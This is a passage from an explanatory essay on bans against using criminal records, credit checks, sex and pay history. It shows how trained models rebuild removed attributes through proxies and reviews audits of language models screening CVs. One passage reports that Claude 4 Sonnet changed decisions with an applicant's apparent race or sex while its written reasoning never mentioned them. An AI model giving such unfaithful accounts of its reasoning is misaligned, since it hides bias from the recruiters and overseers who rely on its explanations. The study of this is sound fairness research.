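Agan and Starr agree that the behaviour is illegal, but in their 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, they call the law against it "famously difficult to enforce". An applicant who never gets a callback rarely learns why, and a legislature has to choose policy based on the enforcement it actually has. Existing racism can't fully explain their results, because the same firms had treated Black and white applicants almost equally when they could still see criminal records. Delaying the record check doesn't remove the incentive to guess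 who has a record, since employers still have to pay for the interviews that come before it.

This answer doesn't justify repealing the bans, and Agan and Starr don't argue for repeal. Lawmakers could decide that helping people with records outweighs the harm to Black men without them, or combine the bans with stronger enforcement or with tax credits for employers who hire people with records. J-PAL mentions hiding applicants' names as another possibility, though nobody had yet tested its effects in the United States. A ban can help people with records without harming anyone else if enforcement works, but otherwise much of the harm falls on Black applicants with clean records.

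### Credit checks

In 2012, 47 percent of American employers used credit reports to screen applicants, according to an industry survey. The companies that sell these reports market them as evidence of good character and a low risk of fraud. Washington State restricted the practice in 2007, and by early 2016 ten states had such laws, usually with exemptions for jobs in finance. Black applicants have lower credit scores on average, so supporters expected the bans to help them.

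Bartik and Nelson, by contrast, found that the bans lowered Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Black workers who did get jobs were 4 percentage points more likely to lose them involuntarily. Bartik and Nelson attribute both effects mainly to interviews and other screening tools being noisier for Black applicants.

The rise in job losses helps distinguish this explanation from the stereotyping in the ban-the-box experiment. Employers who underrate Black applicants hire only those who impress them most, so those hires should do unusually well. Employers who can't tell strong applicants from weak ones reject more of the strong and hire more of the weak, so they have to dismiss more of the people they hire, as happened after the bans.

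Shoag and his co-author, Robert Clifford, found that employment rose by between 1.9 and 3.3 percent after the bans in neighbourhoods with average credit scores below 620, with the largest gains in better-paid jobs and the public sector. But employment fell in neighbourhoods with average scores between 630 and 650. Residents there had slightly better credit than the people who gained, and a ban took away that advantage.

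Clifford and Shoag examined 74 million online job ads and found that employers raised education and experience requirements after bans on credit checks, including in low-credit areas. They also found that unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to white people. They think the new requirements may have contributed to this, but they did not follow individual applications, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the requirements and how much from employers relying on race.

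Bans on employer credit checks helped financially distressed job-seekers. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) used a government survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 to identify people who had been unable to meet essential expenses in the past year. People who report this kind of hardship are much more likely to have poor credit scores. The bans raised the job-finding rate of unemployed people in this group by about 28 percent. On average, they found work about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. The improvement appeared only among people looking for the kinds of jobs that the bans covered, which makes it more likely that the bans caused it. These workers also kept their new jobs longer.

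Friedberg and colleagues found no clear change for job-seekers who were not in distress, or for employment overall. Their survey included too few Black job-seekers in states with bans to show what happened to minorities. When they restricted their sample to match the CPS, which Bartik and Nelson used, their overall estimate moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's. Their work therefore doesn't contradict the finding that Black job-seekers were worse off under the bans.

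The gains for people in financial distress are also compatible with the losses because other job-seekers may have become less likely to find work. About 28 percent of the unemployed people in the survey were in distress. If both groups started with the same job-finding rate, a fall of 11 percent among everyone else would cancel out the whole gain, and Friedberg and colleagues could not rule out a fall that large. Some of the people who lost out would be Black job-seekers with good credit, who could no longer prove it. Black people were also more likely than others to be in distress, so the bans probably helped some Black job-seekers and hurt others, as ban-the-box laws did with callbacks.

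### Sex and the price of car insurance

EU law prohibited insurers from charging women and men different prices, except where sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and on 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down, effective 21 December 2012. The law firm HFW's *End to gender discrimination* points out that the court's objection held even where sex had an "unequivocal" statistical link to claims. Insurers lost an input that was accurate on average because sex was a protected attribute.

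Pinsent Masons, another law firm, warned insurers about what they might use in place of sex. Charging builders more because builders have more crashes could be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men. Using shoe size as a direct proxy for sex would be unlawful.

Occupation can become a proxy for sex even if the insurer doesn't intend it. Suppose that young men cost an insurer £1,000 a year in claims and young women £600, whatever their jobs. If the insurer can use sex to set prices, occupation doesn't improve its estimates, so builders and nurses of the same sex pay the same. Now suppose the insurer can no longer use sex, and that 90 percent of young builders and 10 percent of young nurses are men. The average claim is £960 for builders and £640 for nurses, so an insurer that prices by average claims will charge those amounts. A female builder's premium rises from £600 to £960,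 while a male nurse's falls from £1,000 to £640. Most men still pay more than most women, but people whose jobs are unusual for their sex now pay close to what the other sex paid before.

If older men cost only £20 a year more than older women, the same calculation gives a difference of £16 between the two occupations. Occupation should therefore stand in for sex mainly among young drivers, where men and women differ most in risk.

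Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for this pattern by comparing British car insurance quotes across occupations, ages and dates. His results suggest that occupation did stand in for sex after the ruling, but only among young drivers. This age difference makes the result more convincing, because if insurers had just become better at measuring the risks of each occupation, prices for older drivers would probably have changed too. However, insurers' pricing formulas are trade secrets, so McDonald could see only the prices they quoted and not how much weight any insurer gave to occupation.

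Average prices are weaker evidence about proxies. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites an analysis of 7 million quotes by the price-comparison website GoCompare. Between November 2012 and November 2013, women's premiums fell by £59 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. Premiums for women and men together fell by £146, which implies that men's fell by more than women's. This is consistent with the ruling taking effect and proxies undoing only part of it. But the analysis didn't compare these premiums with those in a market the ruling did not affect, so it can't separate the ruling's effect from whatever else made insurance cheaper that year.

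### How past pay compares

The effects of a ban depend on what decision-makers learned from the banned item and what they could use instead. The table compares past pay with the other three items on four points.

| Banned item | Was it accurate? | Was it biased against the group? | Did race or sex stay visible? | Was better individual information available at a price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | A true fact about most applicants, but a disputed guide to how well they work | Yes, since drug convictions differ by race far more than drug use does | Yes, through names | Yes, but only after an interview |
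| Credit report | Useful enough that Black hires lost their jobs more often without it | Black applicants' scores are lower on average, but other screening tools are less reliable for them | Yes | Partly, through interviews and job requirements |
| Sex of a driver | Yes on average, especially for young drivers, but not for each person | No, if price differences matched differences in claims | Insurers could know it but not price on it | Yes, from claims records and devices that monitor driving |
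| Past pay | A good guide to the outside option, a less certain one to productivity | Yes, where earlier employers underpaid women | Usually, through names or interviews | Yes, through questions, interviews and work samples |

#### Accuracy and bias

Hiding accurate information mainly hurts the people it would have helped. Black men with clean records got fewer callbacks, and job-seekers with fair credit probably lost jobs to people with worse credit. Under a pay-history ban, the women most at risk are those whose past pay was high.

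Banning biased information does not always help the people it is biased against. NELP notes that Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, but that Black people are arrested and convicted for drug offences much more often. Criminal records therefore exaggerate the difference in behaviour, much as past pay exaggerates any difference in productivity between women and men. Hiding records still widened the racial gap in callbacks, because employers' guesses exaggerated the difference far more than the records had.

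Recruiters do not seem to make such large mistakes about women's pay. The ban-the-box figures imply that employers thought most young Black applicants had a felony conviction, but in the two-sided audit, women who did not disclose their salaries got offers almost as high as those of men who did not disclose theirs. A pay-history ban therefore seems less likely to backfire through stereotyping, at least in software engineering, the only occupation the audit covered.

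#### Visibility and the price of better information

Employers can still see race and sex under all three hiring bans, but sex is the less tempting proxy. Women's pay overlaps heavily with men's, so an applicant's sex reveals little about what she earned. Her last employer and job title are much better guides. Employers might still rely on sex, though, since those in the GED study ignored the better proxy and used race.

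The insurance case shows that removing a protected attribute from a decision doesn't remove its influence if other permitted information correlates with it. Most employers under a pay-history ban can still see an applicant's sex, so they have less need for such proxies than insurers had after the Test-Achats ruling, but they might use sex directly.

Better information reduces that risk only if employers can get it before they make the decision. Employers in Barach and Horton's study could question applicants within minutes, and did. Under ban-the-box laws, employers could eventually see the criminal record itself, but they had to interview the applicant first, and many seem to have used race to decide whom to interview. Employers can use past pay both to screen applicants and to set salaries. By the time an employer sets a salary, it has usually interviewed the applicant and has less need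 to guess from her sex. When it screens a large number of applications, it knows little about anyone, and a rejected applicant has no chance to correct a wrong guess. A pay-history ban is therefore most likely to increase reliance on sex in the first round of screening, an effect that studies of new hires' wages would miss.

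## Why a trained model can rebuild a removed input

In the cases so far, people who lost a piece of information had to decide what to use instead. A trained model makes the same kind of substitution automatically because of how it learns.

To build a model that proposes salaries, a firm collects the files of people it has already hired. Each file contains inputs, such as education and experience, and a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, in this case the person's salary. A simple model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to predict a salary. Training searches for the weights that bring these predictions as close as possible to the labels, and the firm then uses those weights to score new applicants. More complex models don't have one weight per input, but their training has the same aim. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess describe a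 lender whose algorithm uses records of past defaults to produce a formula linking income and credit score to the chance of default.

Training gives weight to any input that improves the predictions, whatever the reason. If sex helped to predict past salaries and the firm deletes the column for sex, some of that column's weight moves to other inputs that correlate with sex. Computer scientists call this overlap redundant encoding, because the data contain the same fact more than once. They call simply deleting the column "fairness through unawareness". Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025) note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that lending models typically exclude race and gender to comply with the law, yet can still favour some groups.

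### Deleting one column

Suppose a firm employs equal numbers of women and men, and its historic pay, in thousands of dollars, follows the formula

pay = 50 + 2x − 6z

where z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and x is 1 for anyone with a certain professional certificate. Eighty percent of the women and 20 percent of the men have the certificate. It added $2,000 to a person's pay, while being a woman took away $6,000. Women earned 45.6 on average and men 50.4. A model trained on both inputs reproduces the formula, and with it the gap of 4.8.

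The firm now deletes z and retrains the model. Four in five certificate holders are women and four in five of the others are men, so holders earned 47.2 on average and everyone else averaged 48.8. With x as its only input, the model can do no better than predict those two averages. The weight on the certificate therefore moves from +2 to −1.6, and women's average prediction is still 0.96 below men's.

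Economists know this shift as omitted-variable bias. The new weight on x equals its old weight plus the weight on z multiplied by the difference in the share of women between people with and without the certificate:

2 + (−6 × 0.6) = −1.6

The weight stays the same only if sex doesn't help to predict pay or doesn't correlate with the certificate. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies the formula to the risk scores that some American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. In its invented example, 80 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants have a criminal record. A record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points when race is among the inputs and by 70.7 points when race is left out.

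Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor (2011) proposed a different method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They keep the protected attribute during training, so that the other weights don't absorb its effect, and then ignore each person's own value when scoring. In the example, the firm trains on x and z but scores everyone as if z were 0.5, its average. The formula becomes 47 + 2x. Women score 1.2 higher than men on average, because more of them have the certificate.

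| Person | Model uses sex | Firm deletes sex and retrains | Pope and Sydnor's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with certificate | 46.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |
| Woman without | 44.0 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| Man with certificate | 52.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |
| Man without | 50.0 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| Average woman | 45.6 | 47.52 | 48.6 |
| Average man | 50.4 | 48.48 | 47.4 |

Deletion removes four-fifths of the gap between women and men, but it also causes a useful qualification, the certificate, to lower a worker's prediction. The prediction falls by $4,800 for a man with the certificate and rises by the same amount for a woman without it. The largest changes affect people who are unusual for their sex, as with female builders and male nurses buying car insurance. Workers who learn that the certificate lowers their prediction have a reason not to earn one.

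Pope and Sydnor's method can make predictions less accurate. In this example, it misses everyone's historic pay by $3,000, while the model without z has a typical error of $2,400. Even predicting 48 for everybody would do slightly better, with a typical error of about $2,500. That result depends on the size of the penalty for women relative to the value of the certificate. Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from a US programme that selects unemployed people for help with finding work, and they say it preserves accuracy compared with banning contentious inputs outright. The error in the pay example matters less than it seems, because a perfectly accurate prediction of historic pay would include the $6,000 penalty.

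As an alternative, Yang and Dobbie suggest training the model on white defendants only and applying the resulting weights to everyone. For pay, this would mean training on men only, which gives 50 + 2x. Women would again be 1.2 ahead, but no man's prediction would fall below his historic pay. The average prediction would rise by $3,000, so a firm that set salaries this way would have to fund the increase.

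### Many weak clues

With only the certificate to go on, the model identifies women poorly. Real files contain far more information. Suppose the firm adds other traits that have no effect on pay, each of which is also held by 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men. Among people of the same sex, having one trait says nothing about having another. A model flexible enough to learn from combinations of traits would then predict these gaps:

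| Permitted traits | Predicted gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 4.50 |
| Enough to identify sex exactly | 4.80 |

None of the ten traits identifies women better than the certificate does, but together they restore almost the whole gap. Once the traits identify sex exactly, deleting the sex column has no effect. With ten traits, a model that can only add up a separate weight for each trait would reach a gap of 3.9, compared with 4.5 for the flexible model.

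Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, describe how an AI system that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries could infer an applicant's sex after that information has been removed. Some hobbies are more popular with one sex. In many languages, the endings of nouns and adjectives reveal the writer's sex. The age at which someone started university also reveals it in places where only men do compulsory military service. A firm that removed all three clues could not be sure that no others remained.

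Even the times of taxi journeys, which nobody would have listed as a proxy for religion, may reveal it. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) retells how Noah Deneau wondered whether anonymised records of New York taxis could show which drivers were devout Muslims. He looked for drivers who were regularly inactive during the five daily prayer times and quickly found four who seemed to fit.

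Even ordinary financial data contain a lot of information about protected attributes. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) removed one protected attribute at a time from a set of Boston mortgage applications and tried to predict it from the remaining data. Given one applicant above the area's median age and one below it, the prediction ranked the two correctly 84 percent of the time. The figure for marital status was 90 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent for either. Most of the inputs were traditional, so Gillis expects that lenders with richer data could predict these attributes more accurately.

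Deleting the likeliest proxies as well has only a limited effect. Gillis trained a model to predict default from the same applications, using simulated defaults, and compared the median predicted risk for white and non-white borrowers. When she removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it, the difference between the medians shrank but did not disappear. Part of the shrinkage occurred because the model had less information, which pushed every borrower's predicted risk towards the average.

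A stricter policy would delete every input that correlates with the protected attribute. Yang and Dobbie examined what this would remove, using records of more than 264,000 cases in which New York City courts released a Black or white man before trial. Every input they tried correlated with race, including age, the current charge and previous convictions, so the policy would have deleted them all. Designers of existing tools differ on which inputs to exclude. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight tools from American criminal justice and found that all eight left out race but kept some measure of past crime, while six left out education, employment or both.

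A model that could rebuild a removed input may not rely on it much. In the New York data, a drink-driving charge lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 6.4 percentage points when race was among the inputs and by 7.2 points when it was not. Most of the other weights changed even less. Race added only 3.5 points to the prediction once the model had the other inputs, so they had little of its effect to absorb when it was removed. Yang and Dobbie nevertheless report that substantially fewer Black defendants would be detained under their two methods than under common tools. Small changes in weights can produce that result if many defendants have scores near the cut-off.

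Gillis distinguishes two reasons why a protected attribute might improve predictions. It may stand in for something missing from the data, as race may stand in for wealth when a lender can't see an applicant's savings. Better data on savings then reduce the need for race or its proxies. Or the attribute may matter directly, as age does for an applicant's future income. Better data then only help the model rebuild the attribute from other inputs. More data can therefore reduce or increase the use of proxies, depending on why the attribute was useful.

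### What the remaining gap consists of

In the pay example, deleting sex left women $960 behind men, which is the difference between two larger effects. The weight on the certificate fell by $3,600. Women are 60 percentage points more likely than men to hold one, so the change costs them $2,160 relative to men. This is the proxy effect, in which the certificate stands in for sex. The certificate's original value of $2,000 gives women an advantage of $1,200, which reduces the gap to $960. If women had been 80 percentage points more likely to hold a certificate worth much more, the two effects could have cancelled out, and a firm that saw no gap might have concluded that its model had no proxies.

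In the court example, the two effects add up instead. When the model leaves out race, Black defendants' average predicted risk is 35 percentage points higher than white defendants'. Pope and Sydnor's method reduces the difference to 27 points. The remaining difference exists because more of the Black defendants in the example have a criminal record, a permitted trait that does predict missed court dates.

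Yang and Dobbie consider this remaining difference acceptable because the model gives the same score to a Black and a white defendant with the same record. Others would object that the police may have arrested the two men at different rates for the same behaviour. Yang and Dobbie sympathise with this objection but know of no systematic way to correct for unequal arrest rates, in algorithms or in human decisions. Pay history presents the same difficulty, since an earlier employer may have set the pay unfairly.

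The salaries used as training labels can also be wrong. Suppose the certificate adds $5,000 to what a worker produces, but employers have paid only $2,000 for it because they regard the skill as women's work. If women and men are otherwise equally productive, women produce $3,000 more than men on average, but Pope and Sydnor's method predicts salaries only $1,200 higher for them. If the firm removes both sex and the certificate, the model predicts $48,000 for everyone. No choice of inputs can recover the certificate's full value, because the model learns that value from salaries that understate it.

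Pope and Sydnor's method removes one kind of error in the labels, a penalty that falls equally on all women with the same qualifications, but not underpayment that affects women through the qualifications themselves. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that their methods don't directly address mistaken labels. They recommend choosing an outcome that is measured more fairly, and suggest that training on white defendants alone may help if their arrest records are more reliable. A firm could similarly train its model on sales or finished work instead of salaries, though many jobs have no such measure and managers' ratings may be as biased as pay.

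Some labels are missing. A court must release a defendant to learn whether he will miss a hearing, and a firm must hire an applicant to learn how well she works. If the firm used to reject good applicants from some group, its records contain few examples that would correct the mistake.

### When the removed input is past pay

The same arithmetic applies when a firm removes past pay from a model, even though past pay is a signal and not a protected attribute. Suppose the firm used to offer everyone their past pay plus 10 percent, and that among people with similar files, women had earned $54,000 on average and men $60,000. A model trained on those offers, with past pay and sex as inputs, puts all its weight on past pay and none on sex.

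Once the firm removes past pay and retrains the model, the best remaining guess is the average offer for each sex, $59,400 for women and $66,000 for men. The average gap is still $6,600, but the model now bases it on sex instead of past pay. A woman who had earned $60,000 is offered $6,600 less than before, while one who had earned $48,000 is offered $6,600 more. If the firm deletes sex too, the model shifts part of its weight to the certificate and other correlated traits.

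Critics of pay-history bans predicted this outcome for human employers. Accurate training on past offers is enough to produce it, without any stereotype or mistaken belief. A model is less able to rebuild an individual's past pay than her sex. Like an employer, it can estimate the usual pay for her old job but not how far her own pay differed from it. Removing past pay therefore erases individual differences but leaves the average difference between groups, if the remaining inputs identify the groups well enough.

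A ban also doesn't change the labels, which are salaries employers have already set. Before the ban, employers often knew what applicants used to earn, so the salaries they set reflect that past pay. A model trained on those salaries will reproduce the average effect of past pay even if the firm never asks about it again. Training only on salaries set after the ban would help, but perhaps not much, since Sinha found that bans only modestly weakened the link between old and new pay.

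### Training with protected attributes

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that a lender can make an algorithm fair by controlling its inputs. She criticises three ways of doing this: deleting the protected attribute, deleting its proxies too, and allowing only inputs from an approved list. The traditional inputs on an approved list can themselves be proxies, and the list may shut out people whom newer data would help, such as reliable borrowers with little credit history. Gillis would rather have regulators test the algorithm's results.

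The main argument for keeping protected attributes in training is that a firm can't subtract an influence it hasn't measured. In the pay example, the firm can restore the certificate's weight of +2 only if z is in the training data. Yang and Dobbie cite several scholars who reach the same conclusion. Zachary Harned and Hanna Wallach, for instance, describe using the attribute in training but hiding it when the model makes decisions as a "middle ground."

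Critics answer that this still sorts people by race or sex. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include such methods among their possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but concede that the process explicitly discriminates to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that equal treatment concerns how a decision treats individuals. Under their method, two people who differ only in race always get the same score. A model that leaves race out, by contrast, may penalise someone for a trait mainly because other people with that trait are Black.

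This reply is convincing where the attribute affects the label because of discrimination, but less so where the groups really differ. If older borrowers default more often, a lender that ignores age charges younger borrowers too much and older borrowers too little for the risk they pose. Gillis points out that this blurs the line between preventing discrimination and favouring a group. The European Court of Justice accepted such a subsidy between women and men when it stopped insurers from pricing by sex. Training with the attribute makes the subsidy larger than deleting it does, because training with it also removes the proxies that would have undone part of the subsidy.

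A more ambitious use of protected attributes lets the model weigh the same evidence differently for different groups. Gillis imagines a lender that can't observe ability and uses college attendance to estimate it. Ability is spread equally across groups, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower. A model without race must weigh college attendance the same way for everyone, so it overstates minority borrowers' risk. In Gillis's simulation, adding race brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

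This requires the lender to use each borrower's race when scoring, so two people with otherwise identical files can get different scores. The equal-treatment objection is much stronger here than when race is used only in training. Adding the attribute also doesn't reliably help. Gillis warns that doing so can widen disparities when the attribute relates directly to the outcome, and that the effect is hard to predict.

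At least one public agency has designed a tool that uses race at the decision stage. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (Purdy and Glass, 2020) describes a model that estimates, for Oregon's child welfare service, whether a child who returns from care to the family will have to leave again within a year. The model gives each child a risk score, and the cut-offs that turn scores into risk levels differ by race and ethnicity. Purdy and Glass chose the cut-offs so that the rates of false alarms and missed cases would each be about the same in every group. The tool's advisers, who included former foster youth and child welfare staff, chose that definition of fairness over several others.

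Collecting protected attributes also creates a risk of misuse. A firm that asks applicants about race or religion to train a fair model could use the answers to reject them. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, recognise the threat to privacy but think leaving discrimination undetected is worse. They propose restricting access to the data, for example to auditors. Refusing to collect the attributes gives limited protection, because a firm that wants to discriminate could guess them from surnames and addresses. But such guesses are less accurate than applicants' own answers, and people who distrust employers may reasonably prefer not to answer. The risk is smaller for sex, which most employers already have on file for their own staff.

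A firm may avoid these methods for fear of being sued. Yang and Dobbie knew of no one using either of their methods in 2020, which they attribute to the common assumption that the law forbids any use of race. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* argues that some proposed corrections are indeed unlikely to be legally valid, and offers a statistical test for deciding which inputs a model may use. Whether courts would accept training with a protected attribute depends on the jurisdiction, but deleting the attribute is also legally risky if the model still produces unequal results.

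### How a model differs from an employer

A manager can guess an applicant's past pay from a few clues but can't weigh forty hobbies, dates and phrases together for each of a thousand applicants. A model can combine that many clues at almost no extra cost per applicant. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect proxy discrimination to become a bigger problem as AI improves and firms gather more data.

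A model need not repeat people's crudest mistakes. In Agan and Starr's experiment, employers who could not see criminal records relied on race and ignored the GED, a much better predictor of whether an applicant had a record. A model trained on accurate conviction data would give the GED more weight and race much less. But a firm is more likely to have data on whom its recruiters called back. A model trained on that data would learn to copy the recruiters' decisions, including their mistakes about race, by using names or anything else in the file that reveals race.

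An employer can also respond to a missing signal by questioning more applicants, as employers did when Barach and Horton hid past wages. A scoring model can't decide by itself to interview more people. It uses the inputs its designers chose, and retraining spreads the removed input's weight among those that remain. The firm could add a work sample or let an AI agent ask applicants follow-up questions, but it may not want to if it bought the model to save time on screening.

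A model is easier to test for bias than a manager because its owner can run it again. The firm can change the sex on a file and see whether the score moves. It can also train one version with the protected attribute and one without, and look for weights that change as the certificate's did. A manager cannot reconsider an applicant while forgetting that she is a woman. Kim and Eisler (2026) note that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases measurable under controlled conditions. They argue that the law on practices with unequal effects is therefore better suited to algorithms than to the human decisions legislators wrote it for.

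Inspection has limits, though. Gillis and Spiess point out that automated rules are more transparent than human decisions, but their complexity makes that transparency less useful in practice. A list of a thousand weights may reveal little, especially if the proxy is a combination of inputs that look harmless separately. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson's *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* presents algorithms that search for such proxies in a relatively simple kind of model. Outsiders usually can't search at all. McDonald could at least compare insurers' quotes, but a rejected job applicant sees only her own result.

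## Studies of AI systems that were denied protected inputs

Researchers can run the same file through a model twice, changing one item, and measure how much that item affects the result. Most recent studies of this kind test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Employers increasingly use these models to screen CVs. Unlike the salary model in the earlier example, which learned from one firm's past decisions, a language model learns from a vast amount of general text. Its developer then trains it further to behave acceptably. Either stage can affect how the model treats women and men, or Black and white applicants.

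### Changing only the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models screen applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The difference in callbacks therefore measures what hiding the names would change.

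GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists found when they sent similar applications to 108 large American firms. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance, and four showed no clear difference. Of the 12 newer models tested for differences by sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. With most of these models, hiding names would remove a small advantage for Black applicants and women.

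Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected at first and later came closer to neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. It chose the applicant with the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the applicant with the white name in about 1,460, so the average gap was only 3 percentage points.

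The same thing may happen with Indian surnames. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put 80 names on each CV, some with surnames common among castes and tribes that India's constitution protects. On average, none of the four models they tested treated these surnames differently from the others. But one model, which gave a complete software CV 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, gave it 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy after the researchers removed two required qualifications. A cut-off of 73 best matches that model's own shortlisting decisions, so it would probably have shortlisted only Duraisamy.

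With so many combinations of names and CVs, a few extreme pairs are bound to occur, and some of the variation may be noise between runs. Still, hiding names could make decisions less arbitrary even where it doesn't change the average outcome for any group.

### CVs with the names removed

Hiding names achieves less if the rest of the CV also reveals the applicant's race or sex. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified applicants and let them decline to choose. The CVs indicated race and sex either only through names or through an award or membership, such as a prize from a professional association for the applicant's group. Models generally declined less often when the CVs contained awards or memberships, so an employer that hid only the names would leave the stronger signal in place.

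With those stronger signals, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14 percent of pairs and other groups in 24 percent on average. The wording may explain part of that difference, since a model might treat a prize for white professionals as suspect, as many people would. GPT-5 chose all groups about equally often when it had to pick someone.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on ordinary CV details in Singapore. They wrote 100 CVs without names for real job ads and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of women or men in four ethnic groups. The models could identify both ethnicity and sex with high accuracy.

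Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. But the researchers always removed them last, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a model would identify ethnicity from other clues, such as volunteering at a mosque. Identifying sex took several clues. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies as well. Similarly, in the earlier example, ten weak traits together restored almost the whole pay gap.

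When models compared each CV with added details against the plain CV, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men won most often and Indian applicants least often. When models scored each CV separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, and Malay women came last. The ranking was fairly consistent across models, though the gaps were small compared with the overall effect of the added details. The average group reached the top score in only about 30 percent of jobs, even though every CV for a job had the same qualifications.

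Some of those details could be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, may indicate technical interest. To rule this out, Tan and colleagues tested four models on candidate profiles that differed only in the stated language. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, although no job ad required a language. This preference might still reflect Mandarin's usefulness in a city where three-quarters of residents are Chinese.

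Wording can reveal sex even without hobbies or clubs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models, from which the researchers had removed identifying details and gendered grammar. A simple statistical method could still predict sex well from the remaining words but could barely predict ethnicity. In CVs from the Qwen family of models, the revealing words included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). These words reflect how models describe women and men differently, so they matter mainly for applicants who let a chatbot write their CV.

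Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether an applicant's college could reveal their race. They added a line to real, anonymised CVs saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. None of these studies tested home addresses, which can also indicate race in segregated cities.

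The American studies of newer models mostly found a preference for Black applicants and women, while the Singaporean one found a preference for men and for Chinese and white applicants. This may be because developers have concentrated on the groups and names that American researchers test most. If so, a model that passes an American audit may still disadvantage minorities elsewhere.

### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

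Employers can instruct a model not to consider protected attributes, and in simple tests this works. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and found racial gaps close to zero in both commercial and freely available models.

The gaps came back when the researchers kept the instructions but made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants with the same CV. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

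Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for reasons was unreliable. It narrowed the gap between groups in some models, widened it in others, and slightly widened it on average.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who read it would have seen no sign of bias.

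These results also limit what the name tests can show. Gao and colleagues gave models only the firm, job title, location and date of each ad, so a model that showed no gap in those tests might show one if given a fuller description.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the model's "direction" for race. When the model read a CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for sex.

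The edits brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the edits targeted race and still removed most of that gap, so the models must have been inferring race. Unlike deleting a name, which removes one clue, the edits reduce a model's use of race wherever it came from. They lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. They also require access to a model's internal workings, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

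### What invented CVs leave out

Because nothing else in the file differs, experiments like these can establish that a name or hobby changes a model's answer, but not how often that happens to real applicants. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose obvious cultural markers, and they warn against reading the gaps they found as real-world discrimination rates.

Tests that change only the name on a CV also miss one of the main ways a model could disadvantage women. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a three-year career break. It passes these tests because it treats a woman and a man with the same break alike. Among real applicants, however, more women than men have such breaks, so more women lose points. To detect this, a researcher has to use real applicants' files or vary the break itself.

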